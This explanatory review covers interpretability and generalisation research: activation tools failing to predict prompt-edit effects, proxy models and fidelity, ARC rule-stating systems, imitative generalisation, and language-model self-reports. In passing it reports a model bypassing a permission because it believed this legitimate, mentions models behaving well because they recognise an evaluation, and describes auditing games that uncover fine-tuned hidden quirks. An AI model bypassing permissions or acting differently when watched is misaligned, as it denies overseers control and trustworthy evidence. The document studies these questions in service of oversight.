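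Such an investigation costs about $2. The researchers don't assume the resulting explanations are correct, and they score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The measured change was at least 50 points for true claims and at most 15 for false ones. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they describe edits the investigator had considered worth trying.

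Another model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In one condition it read only the transcript, meaning the original conversation. In the others it could also make up to five queries to a tool that reads activations, the internal values a model produces as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of each activation. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation down into a few features, which come with short labels. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the AUCs were:

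| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers also found no benefit with a second target model, with more queries, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving how the predictor used each tool.

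### Why the tools didn't help

The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. In the natural-language autoencoder's output, the researchers found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But these hints mostly repeated what was already in the transcript, and adding them to the transcript-only prediction changed its AUC by just 0.001.

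The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The natural-language autoencoder made Claude more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one failure, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. Without the autoencoder's descriptions, the predictor traced the name to that setting and gave a 56% chance that the edit would change the behaviour. With the descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it attributed the lookup to Gemma's recall of a well-known name, and its estimate fell to 32%.

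In other cases the tool helped. Gemma wrongly explained a piece of computer-generated code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The claim was that Gemma would give the same explanation if the snippet appeared alone. The descriptions all mentioned compiler optimisation and none mentioned the surrounding code, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association. The predictor's estimate that the claim was true rose from 25% to 72%, and the claim was true.

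These results conflict with earlier successes for the same kinds of tool in "auditing games", where researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk and another model tries to discover it. This fine-tuning often leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, and an auditor can look for those, whereas the causes in CHIVE were ordinary parts of the prompt.

The tools might still help by suggesting explanations to test later. The researchers examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, which hadn't seen the published explanations. In at least 60% of attempts, the models identified the cause within their first three guesses. The tool may have helped in those cases, but it wasn't needed to find the hypothesis.

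The researchers acknowledge several limits. Anyone who can run the target can test an edit directly, so the task is only a substitute for questions that can't be tested this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised an evaluation. They didn't let predictors intervene on the model's internals, since that would come close to running the experiment, and nobody knows how high a score is possible without intervening. The study also didn't test methods that analyse a model's weights or circuits, which might contain causal information that activations lack.

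In a summary of the work, *Would this change your answer?* notes that Anthropic, where most of the researchers work, uses such tools in the safety reports it publishes with its models. Those reports usually concern more sophisticated behaviour, which may have clearer internal representations. They often describe what a model believed, such as that bypassing a permission was legitimate. The researchers note that such a claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission without that belief, and recommend treating causal claims of this kind as no more than suggestive.

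### Training models on the results

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, each on roughly 40,000 claims about its own behaviour. Each model read one of its own conversations and answered yes or no to whether a certain edit would change its behaviour. On new conversations, both models became much better at this, and their AUCs were within 0.03 of that of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without this training. This was true even for conversations from a different source, an automated tool that puts models in risky situations.

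The training also helped with a type of question it hadn't included. The models answered questions that came with hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and predicted whether removing the hint would change their answer. When users gave their own opinion about a personal dispute, the original Qwen3-8B always predicted a change. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where the opinion mattered and 9% where it didn't. The larger model's AUC improved, but it still predicted a change in only 11% of the cases where the opinion mattered.

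A model might learn this from access to its own internal workings, or by learning general facts about how it behaves. To tell these apart, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. In both cases, the model learning about itself did no better than the other model. The simplest explanation is that the training taught patterns that any observer could learn from enough experiments. An earlier study with the same two models had found an advantage for self-prediction on questions with hints, so the issue isn't settled.

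### How these findings fit together

Internal evidence helps only if it adds to what an observer can already work out. In the bracket study, networks that followed different rules gave almost identical answers to familiar strings, so an observer couldn't tell from those answers which rule a network would follow next. In CHIVE, the predictor could draw on a detailed conversation and a lot of knowledge about how language models behave, and it got an AUC of about 0.81 before using any tool.

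The studies also differed in how researchers connected internal features to behaviour. Huang and colleagues swapped internal values and checked the result. Li and colleagues used hundreds of networks to show which attention patterns went with which rule. CHIVE's predictors had neither kind of evidence. They received descriptions of a single model's activations, with no record of which descriptions had gone with which effects in the past. The researchers suggest that a tool trained on CHIVE's experiments might do better, but nobody has yet shown this.

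The kind of prediction also matters. Li and colleagues only needed to predict which of two general rules a network would tend to follow, so it mattered little if a particular head changed roles. A CHIVE claim concerns one edit to one prompt, and knowing roughly what the model represents may not be enough to predict the edit's effect.

Examining a model's internals would be most valuable when nobody knows what new input to try, but none of the three studies tested that case. Running a bracket network on a few strings like `())(` would identify the counting rule more directly than examining its attention heads. Li and colleagues knew to look for heads that track depth because they already had the nesting rule in mind. They found the first-symbol rule, which they hadn't planned for, from the networks' answers to new strings.

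## Can an opaque model be replaced by a rule that people can read?

Suppose the bank wants a rule that its loan officers can read. It could run its network on many application forms and train a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer, to give the same answers. The tree would be a proxy model, a simpler model built to imitate another so that people can study it instead, and it would have to match the network to describe it accurately. The bank could also retire the network and let the tree make the decisions. The tree would then be a complete description of how those decisions are made, but they may be worse than the network's.

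### Fidelity

The usual measure of a proxy *g* is its fidelity, the probability that it gives the same output as the original model *h*:

Fidelity(*g*) = P[*g*(*X*) = *h*(*X*)], with *X* drawn from *D*.

This is behavioural faithfulness on one distribution of inputs, *D*. The formula doesn't use the true labels, so a proxy can have perfect fidelity to a model that is often wrong. Anyone who can run the model can also measure fidelity on as many inputs as they like, because they don't need labels. For numerical outputs, the size of the difference between *g* and *h* replaces the probability of a match.

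The result can depend heavily on *D*. The line *y* = *x* stays within about 0.02 of the curve *y* = sin(*x*) for inputs from 0 to 0.5, but at *x* = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 0.14. A proxy that fits better on the familiar inputs can be worse on others. The formula *y* = *x* − *x*³/6 has an error about 80 times smaller than the line's at *x* = 0.5, but at *x* = 5 it is wrong by 14.9, compared with 6.0 for the line. The bank can reduce this risk by comparing its tree with the network on unusual forms, such as those of self-employed applicants, but someone has to think of those forms first.

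### Programs that reproduce single answers

A proxy can also be a short computer program. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that reproduce wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers gave a language model a correct program for the puzzle and a wrong answer, and asked it to edit a few lines of the program. They ran each edited program and kept it only if it produced exactly that answer.

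In one puzzle, the correct rule colours the least common shape red and the others blue. People's most common wrong answer matched a program that colours the rightmost shape red. This program also gets the first two of the three examples right, so a person who didn't check the third could easily have adopted the same rule. The method found matching programs for 51.5% of the wrong answers from the language model Qwen3.5-27B. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was 54.4% when the model reasoned at length and 62.8% when it reasoned briefly.

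Each program has to match only one output grid, so a match is weak evidence about the rule. The method typically found two different programs for each wrong grid that people produced, and two programs that agree on one grid may disagree on the next. LeGris and colleagues also note that the programs don't describe how anyone arrived at the rule.

Patterns across many programs are more informative. On puzzles that people and all the models sometimes got wrong, the programs produced from wrong answers were shorter than those the same method produced from correct answers. The difference was 12% for Qwen and 29% for GPT-OSS with brief reasoning, which suggests that models use simpler rules when they reason less. Like other measures of simplicity, program length depends on the language used, and this one was designed for ARC.

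### Simplifying part of a network

Researchers can also keep most of a network and simplify one part of it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a network simplified this way still matches the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks had to predict closing brackets, each of which must have the same type as the most recent bracket still open. The trained networks appeared to calculate each bracket's depth in the first layer and use it in the second to find that opening bracket.

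An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, with a list for each earlier position, called a key. The better the match, the more the head draws on that position. The researchers simplified the second layer in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most, a technique known as singular value decomposition.
- They sorted similar keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
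- They put all the attention on the single best match, which they called one-hot attention.

They chose the directions and clusters using 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention requires no data. The results were:

| Test strings | Original network | Fewer directions, or clusters | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns of opening and closing | perfect accuracy | close match to the original | close match |
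| Unfamiliar patterns | nearly perfect accuracy | worse match | close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% accuracy | worse match | slightly more accurate than the original |

With only four directions, the proxy's predictions almost matched the original's on familiar patterns but differed considerably on unfamiliar ones. With eight directions, the proxy did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original usually succeeded.

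Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified versions kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer ones. Suppose a proxy uses only whether the bracket to be closed is at an odd or even depth. It finds the most recent opening bracket at such a depth and predicts the bracket that closes it. This always works for strings with at most two levels of nesting, so the loss could go unnoticed. But after `([{}]`, the next closing bracket has to match `(`, at depth 1. The most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is `{`, at depth 3, so the proxy wrongly predicts `}`.

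The researchers then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and tested the networks on Java and three other programming languages. The simplified networks matched the originals less often on the other languages, but showed no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. The largest gaps were for characters that required copying a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that seemed to do this copying reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

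In most of these tests, the proxies understated how well the original generalised, although one might expect simpler models to generalise better. A developer who studied the four-direction proxy would predict failures on unfamiliar strings that the network handles well. The bracket results are better evidence of this understatement than the code results. For the code task, the researchers counted only characters that the original predicted correctly, so every disagreement was an error by the proxy. One-hot attention shows that a proxy can also overstate generalisation. The networks were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger differences.

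Fitting the proxy to a wider range of inputs might help, but Friedman and colleagues doubt that it would always be enough. A feature can be important on unfamiliar inputs but account for little of the variation in a network's internal values. Methods that keep only the largest variations will discard such a feature.

### Sparse features as proxies

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which can approximately reconstruct a layer's values from the few features they extract. If researchers feed the reconstruction into the rest of the network, they get a proxy that they can study one feature at a time.

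Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a guarantee for such proxies. They first collect the features that are active on a sample of text, and build a proxy *g* that uses only those. The average loss *R* of the original model *M* on new text then satisfies

*R*(*M*) ≤ *R*(*g*) + *ε* + Δ*η*,

where *ε* is the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction, *η* is the probability that new text needs a feature outside the collection, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. After adding a margin for sampling error, they obtained useful bounds for three language models, including Llama-3-8B. By "useful" they mean better than the loss of a model that considers every next word equally likely, which is a low standard. The guarantee also applies only to text from the same source as the test data. And because loss depends only on the probability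 of the correct next word, the proxy and the original could still disagree about which wrong words are likely.

Tests on shifted data have been less encouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) built classifiers from small sets of sparse features and found that they lost accuracy when the type of data changed. The researchers asked o1, a language model, to judge from the features' descriptions which ones looked irrelevant to the task. Removing those features recovered only a small part of the loss, so the readable descriptions were little help in finding out what had gone wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an example of another failure, in which one concept appears with a second, and the second with a third. Sparse autoencoders couldn't reconstruct inputs that combined the first and third concepts, even when the researchers gave them the right answers during training.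 Working out the features separately for each input succeeded in this example.

A large reconstruction error can serve as a warning. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses sparse features to adjust an image classifier, but leaves the classifier unchanged when the reconstruction is poor. This prevented much of the harm that the adjustments otherwise caused on unfamiliar images, and it required no labels. A small error is less informative because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, an autoencoder may reproduce a layer's values by a different calculation from the network's own.

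### When the rule makes the prediction

Fidelity is not an issue if the readable rule makes the predictions itself, as the vote among training examples does in a wrapper box. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with direct prediction on ARC puzzles. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on the same puzzles. Another language model had created these puzzles by recombining about a hundred hand-written solutions.

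One copy learned to write programs. For each puzzle, it wrote many candidates, and a computer ran them on the examples, discarded any that gave a wrong output, and applied one of the rest to the new grid. The other copy learned to produce the new grid directly, without stating a rule. The researchers also combined the two by using direct prediction only when no program fitted the examples. The table shows the percentage of 400 test puzzles that each method solved within two attempts:

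| Version | Programs | Direct prediction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 training puzzles, 2,048 programs per test puzzle | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| More training puzzles, 20,000 programs per test puzzle | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
| Reduced version with a few hundred programs per test puzzle | 14% | 32.3% | 36.5% |

The average person solves 60.2% of the puzzles. The direct prediction result in the second row also relied on further training on each test puzzle's examples and on comparing answers across altered versions of the puzzle. Without these additions, direct prediction scored 29.1%. Writing programs was much less effective on a small budget. On a separate private test, the reduced version solved only 4% of puzzles by writing programs and 18% by direct prediction.

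The two methods mostly solved different puzzles. Programs were better at counting, exact calculation and combining several steps, while direct prediction was better at judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Retraining from different random weights produced much the same division, so it wasn't due to chance. Li and colleagues find this surprising because the two methods should converge with unlimited training data.

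This result means that requiring a system to state its rule can change how it generalises, even with the same network design and training puzzles. A program-writing system is therefore a poor guide to what a direct predictor would do. Its chosen program does show exactly how it generalises on a given puzzle, because anyone can run that program on another grid. However, about 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples gave the wrong answer for the new grid, because the examples fitted more than one rule. Reading a program also doesn't explain why the language model proposed it instead of another that fits, so much of the learner's inductive bias remains hidden in an ordinary neural network.

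### Later scores and costs

According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a public competition, the best entries that used only programs or only direct prediction each scored around 40%, and all the top entries combined the two. In 2025 the organisers released ARC-AGI-2, a harder version. The table combines figures from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, with others from *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026):

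| System | Source of the answer | Original ARC | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | Python programs, repeatedly revised | 77.1% | 26.0% | about $2.56 (original ARC) |
| Berman | English instructions, repeatedly revised | 79.6% | 29.4% | not stated |
| Land | programs from several language models | 94.5% | 72.9% | $11.40 and $38.90 |
| NVARC | network trained further on each puzzle | not stated | 24.0% | $0.20 (ARC-AGI-2) |
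| Tiny Recursive Model | network with seven million weights | 45% | 8% | not stated |

The systems didn't all take the same test or use the same language models, so small differences in their scores mean little. Systems that state rules have reached high scores, but searching for a good rule can be expensive. Chollet and colleagues confirmed that repeatedly checking and revising answers raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Stated rules are no longer necessary for high scores on the original puzzles. LeGris and colleagues note that the best reasoning models solve nearly all of them, and the reasoning those models write out doesn't have to be run as a program.

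Pang's system produces Python programs, which give the same output whoever runs them, but Berman's produces English instructions that a language model has to interpret. The complete predictor in Berman's system is therefore the instructions together with that model.

### Learning the prior

Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposes making that reader a person. He objects that a neural network fitted to past data generalises according to a "somewhat strange prior", such as a preference for small weights, which may be far from what a well-informed person would believe. His alternative is to search for a written hypothesis, *Z*, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the known answers. In his example, the data are forecasting questions from recent years, and *Z* contains background assumptions, estimates and methods for extrapolating trends. The best *Z* maximises

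log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*),

where Prior(*Z*) is how probable a person considers *Z* before seeing the data, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*) is the probability the person gives to the answer *y* for case *x*, assuming that *Z* is true. The sum covers all the labelled cases. This is Bayesian updating, with people supplying the probabilities and a machine doing the search.

Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version, which she describes as a research proposal rather than an algorithm:

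1. People judge how plausible various hypotheses are, and how probable the known answers are under each. Networks learn to imitate these judgements, since people couldn't make enough of them.
2. A computer searches for the hypothesis with the highest total. During the search, people keep judging the current candidates and the networks keep training on their judgements.
3. People use the winning hypothesis to answer a random sample of the new cases.
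4. Another network learns to imitate those answers, and then answers the remaining new cases.

In her example, every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. Two instructions fit the labelled photographs equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", and "a photo with many white pixels in the bottom half shows a husky". An ordinary network might learn either rule. People find the description of the dog far more plausible, so that instruction is selected, and people who follow it correctly label a husky on grass.

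To see how the sum works, suppose people give the description of the dog a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the white-pixel rule 1 in 10,000. There are 100 labelled photographs. The table uses natural logarithms:

| Instructions | Probability readers give each correct label | Log prior | Sum over 100 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | 0.99 | −4.6 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
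| White pixels in the bottom half | 0.99 | −9.2 | −1.0 | −10.2 |
| Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | 0.90 | −4.6 | −10.5 | −15.1 |

If readers can apply both instructions equally well, the method selects the description of the dog. If the description leaves them only 90% sure of each label, it selects the white-pixel rule instead. The method therefore favours sensible hypotheses only to the extent that people can use them. Barnes acknowledges that it is hard to explain in words how to recognise a breed, and suggests adding diagrams.

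The last network in the procedure isn't readable either. Its training cases are a random sample of the cases it will answer, so it only has to generalise in distribution, and the written hypothesis handles the change from old photographs to new ones. In a comment on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that such a network could still give catastrophic answers so rarely that none appeared in training. Christiano agreed that the method only limits the average error, and that rare failures would need another solution.

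### Hypotheses too large or too ambiguous to read

A hypothesis that competes with a large network has to contain everything useful that the network learned, so it would be much longer than the few sentences that might be enough to describe a husky. Christiano wrote in the comments that he expected *Z* to be about as large as the network's weights, and that it might have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". Nobody could read all of that, so he suggested debate, in which two AI systems argue about what *Z* implies for a case and quote small parts of it to a human judge. The judge never reads most of *Z*, so the answer depends on whether debate brings out the right parts. Searching for a good hypothesis among such long texts would also be difficult, because text can't be adjusted a little at a time as weights can.

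Readers may also misunderstand the hypothesis. Suppose every husky in the labelled photographs is grey, and some readers think "looks quite like a wolf" means the dog must be grey. They will label all of those photographs correctly but reject a brown husky in the new ones. We can't detect the misunderstanding from the labelled photographs, for the same reason that we can't tell from the green emeralds seen so far whether emeralds are "green" or "grue". Asking several people to label the new photographs might reveal it, if some of them read the phrase differently.

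Barnes considers replacing the text with a neural network whose parts have written labels, such as "this unit indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then leave tasks like detecting edges to the network and read only the labels. But a label can be wrong. If the part that detects snow is labelled "husky detector", the network still gives the right answers for all the old photographs. Barnes hopes people would notice that the "husky detector" gets no input from the parts for ears, tails or fur, and so would give the hypothesis a low prior probability. This check relies on those parts being labelled correctly.

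Replacing a network with a readable rule also relies on the network's concepts having names that people understand. People know what a husky looks like, but Barnes is much less sure how anyone would help them understand instructions about protein folding. If a network relies on the "alien concepts" that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, no accurate label would help a person judge whether the hypothesis is plausible.

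## Can a language model say what it has learned?

A language model can answer questions about itself, so people who want to know how it generalises can also just ask it. The answer is a self-report, a model's own statement about its behaviour or dispositions. Suppose the bank uses a language model to assess loans, and the model tells a regulator that it favours applicants with steady jobs. It could have arrived at this statement in several ways:

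- If the prompt contains past applications and decisions, the model can work out the rule by reading them.
- If the bank fine-tuned the model on those decisions and the prompt doesn't mention them, the model has to draw on the changes that training made to its weights.
- The model can also guess, because most banks favour applicants with steady jobs.

The statement could be true in all three cases. But the guess would be the same whatever the model had learned, so it would be wrong if this bank's decisions had followed an unusual rule. All three cases concern a general rule or tendency, whereas Mayne and colleagues tested explanations of single answers.

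### Rules behind examples in a prompt

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) reports an early test of whether models can state the rules they follow. It introduced a dataset called ArticulateRules, with 29 types of rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The prompt lists strings of five words, each labelled true or false. The model then either labels a new string or states the rule.

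A model might label ordinary strings correctly by following a slightly different rule, so the researchers also tested it on altered strings. For a rule about the word "paris", one altered string contained "parisian". Like any finite set of tests, these cannot rule out every alternative rule. Sherburn and colleagues give the example "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word.

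In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, until it labelled at least 95% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten types of rule. (The paper's detailed results give the threshold as 90%.) They then asked it to state 200 rules of these types, and it got none right, even though any statement that matched its behaviour would have counted, whether or not it was the intended rule. Further training on correct statements of nine types barely helped it state rules of each remaining type. For seven of the ten types, it still never stated the rule correctly.

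The researchers tested each model on the three types of rule that it was best at applying. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3. It also labelled 93% of altered strings correctly, so it could apply some rules more reliably than it could state them. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) cites research from 1989 in which people, too, learned rules that they couldn't put into words.

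A model could state the rule correctly without examining how it labels strings, because the labelled examples are still in the prompt and it can work out the rule from them again, as any reader could. Sherburn and colleagues therefore treat success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation.

### Stated rules for ARC puzzles

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, compared the rules models stated with the answers they gave on harder problems. The study used 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a collection of fairly easy ARC-style puzzles about concepts such as "inside and outside". Three models from 2025 received each grid as a table of numbers from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. The models had to give a rule and an output grid in the same answer.

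The researchers read the rules and sorted them by whether they expressed the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or didn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the test grid.

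| Solver | Correct output grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% |
| People | 73% | 7.3% |

The comparison with people is rough because they saw images instead of numbers. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. Leaving those rules out raises the last figure to 8.9%.

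Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can overstate how well models grasp the intended concepts. But an unintended rule is still useful for understanding how a model generalises, if the model really follows it. Gemini's rule, unlike the intended one, implies that renumbering the colours could change the model's answer. The researchers also mention preliminary experiments on the original ARC puzzles and ARC-AGI-2, which suggest that models do depend on the standard numbering.

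The stated rule matched the model's own grid for 98% of o3's answers, 95% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. A match with one grid is weak evidence, as it was for LeGris and colleagues' programs, and here the model produced the rule and the grid in the same answer. The standard for a match was also lenient. When the puzzles were images, o3 gave the intended rule but a wrong grid for about a fifth of them, yet the researchers judged that 97% of its rules matched its grids. They attributed many of the wrong grids to misreading the image.

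A better test would check a stated rule against the model's answers to many new grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) didn't ask models for rules, but their results suggest that many stated rules would fail such a test. They created 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model overall solved 63% of the grids but solved all ten for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model that states the correct rule may therefore fail to apply it to the next grid.

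Stated rules also vary between attempts. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 test grids three times. A model's rule fell into the same group all three times for only 54% to 56% of the grids. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) reports similar inconsistency in the International Linguistics Olympiad, whose contestants work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a few examples. The strongest models reached medal-level scores, but jurors found that models sometimes gave contradictory analyses of the same phenomenon in different parts of a problem. A stated rule may therefore describe one attempt rather than a stable tendency of the model.

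### Dispositions learned in fine-tuning

After fine-tuning, a model can't reread its training examples to find the rule it learned. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier study, *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. The models could report their new attitude to risk with significant accuracy, even though the training data never described them as having either tendency and the prompts gave no hint of it.

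A question about whether a model seeks or avoids risk has few possible answers. Plunkett and colleagues made lucky guesses much less likely by asking for numbers. Their method was as follows:

1. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options.
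2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The character always chose the option with the higher total after multiplying each attribute's value by its weight. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
3. Each model made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers calculated which weights best explained those choices.
4. In separate conversations, each model stated how heavily it weighed each attribute.

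The researchers then calculated the correlation between the weights behind the model's choices and the weights it stated. Suppose a model's choices for Macbeth show the weights in the top row of this table, and consider three possible reports:

| | Size | Ceiling height | Natural light | Quiet | Walkability | Correlation with choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the choices | −80 | −30 | 100 | 20 | −60 | |
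| Accurate report | −70 | −20 | 90 | 40 | −50 | 0.99 |
| Common-sense report | 80 | 30 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0.06 |
| Report with every weight halved and raised by 50 | 10 | 35 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 1.00 |

The common-sense report describes what most people want in a flat. It might do well for a character who shares those tastes, but the weights are random, so a character is just as likely to prefer small, dark flats, and common sense gives no advantage across 100 characters. The last row shows a weakness of correlation as a measure, which is that it ignores a constant shift. A report can therefore score 1 even if it wrongly implies that Macbeth likes large flats.

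The weights behind the models' choices correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The models' stated weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the weights behind the choices, so the reports were informative but far from precise.

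Common sense could still have contributed if fine-tuning had only partly replaced the models' original preferences. To check this, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models the same questions. The original models' answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models must have drawn on something they acquired in fine-tuning.

The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to about 0.80, the highest they know of for people. Reports also improved for new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. But those preferences weren't random, so general knowledge of what people like may explain part of that accuracy.

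### Accuracy and grounding

A model's report of how it makes choices might be accurate without being caused by the process it describes. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could have taught the models to choose in a certain way and, as a side effect, to describe themselves as choosing that way. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore call a self-report faithful if it is accurate, and grounded if the process it describes causes the report. They use "introspection" only for reports that are both.

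The difference matters when a model changes. Suppose the bank retrains its model to ignore whether applicants have steady jobs. If the model's statement about steady jobs was grounded, the statement should change too. If training instilled the statement separately, the model might keep repeating it.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues found some evidence of this kind. They trained models to predict their own behaviour, and when they later changed that behaviour, the predictions changed with it. The models also predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data predicted it. However, Plunkett and colleagues note that a model could do this by silently working out its answer and then describing it, without knowing the reasons for that answer. The later experiments that trained models on the effects of prompt edits found no advantage for self-prediction.

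Atkinson and colleagues looked for grounding inside the models. They repeated the experiment with invented characters on Qwen3 models, whose weights are public, and defined two measures:

Decision performance = corr(*p̂*, *p*)

Faithfulness = corr(*p̂*, *p̃*)

Here *p* is a character's list of five target weights, *p̂* is the list inferred from the model's choices, and *p̃* is the average of the lists the model states. This kind of faithfulness is behavioural. The researchers trained the models only on choices, not on reports.

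Before this training, all but the smallest model gave reports more accurate than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that common sense guided both the models' choices and their reports. Training on random preferences then made the reports less accurate. Models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion weights learned to choose well, with decision performance around 0.9. Only the largest began to recover its ability to describe its preferences.

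With better training settings, the recovery in the largest model was dramatic:

| Training step | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model made the choices well at both stages, but it could describe what they were based on only at the later stage. Its choices alone would therefore not have shown whether its self-reports were trustworthy.

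This result may not be typical. The researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness, so they partly selected for accurate reports. They also made the model answer immediately. When they let it reason first, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training. In a similar search with Gemma 4, only models with 31 billion weights combined good choices with accurate reports, and their reports did not lag behind their choices.

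The models with four and eight billion parameters ended with clearly negative faithfulness, which nobody has explained. The more an attribute counted in favour of an option in their choices, the lower the weight they tended to report for it, so their reports would have been more accurate if reversed.

### An internal sign of grounding

The researchers had trained the models with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. To find out what changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000, they removed the adapter from one layer after another and measured how much the model's choices and reports deteriorated. The effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the network at step 3,000 than at step 1,000, which suggests that training had moved the information about preferences to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that a model can state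 a preference only if the information is available before the layers that turn information into words.

They tested this idea on the model with 14 billion weights, which has 40 layers and couldn't describe its preferences after ordinary training. When they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model still learned to choose well, and its reports became much more accurate. Training only the later layers gave faithfulness scores around zero or negative, so the improvement wasn't just because fewer weights could change. Where the information is therefore affects whether this model can report it, although it's still unclear why the information moves.

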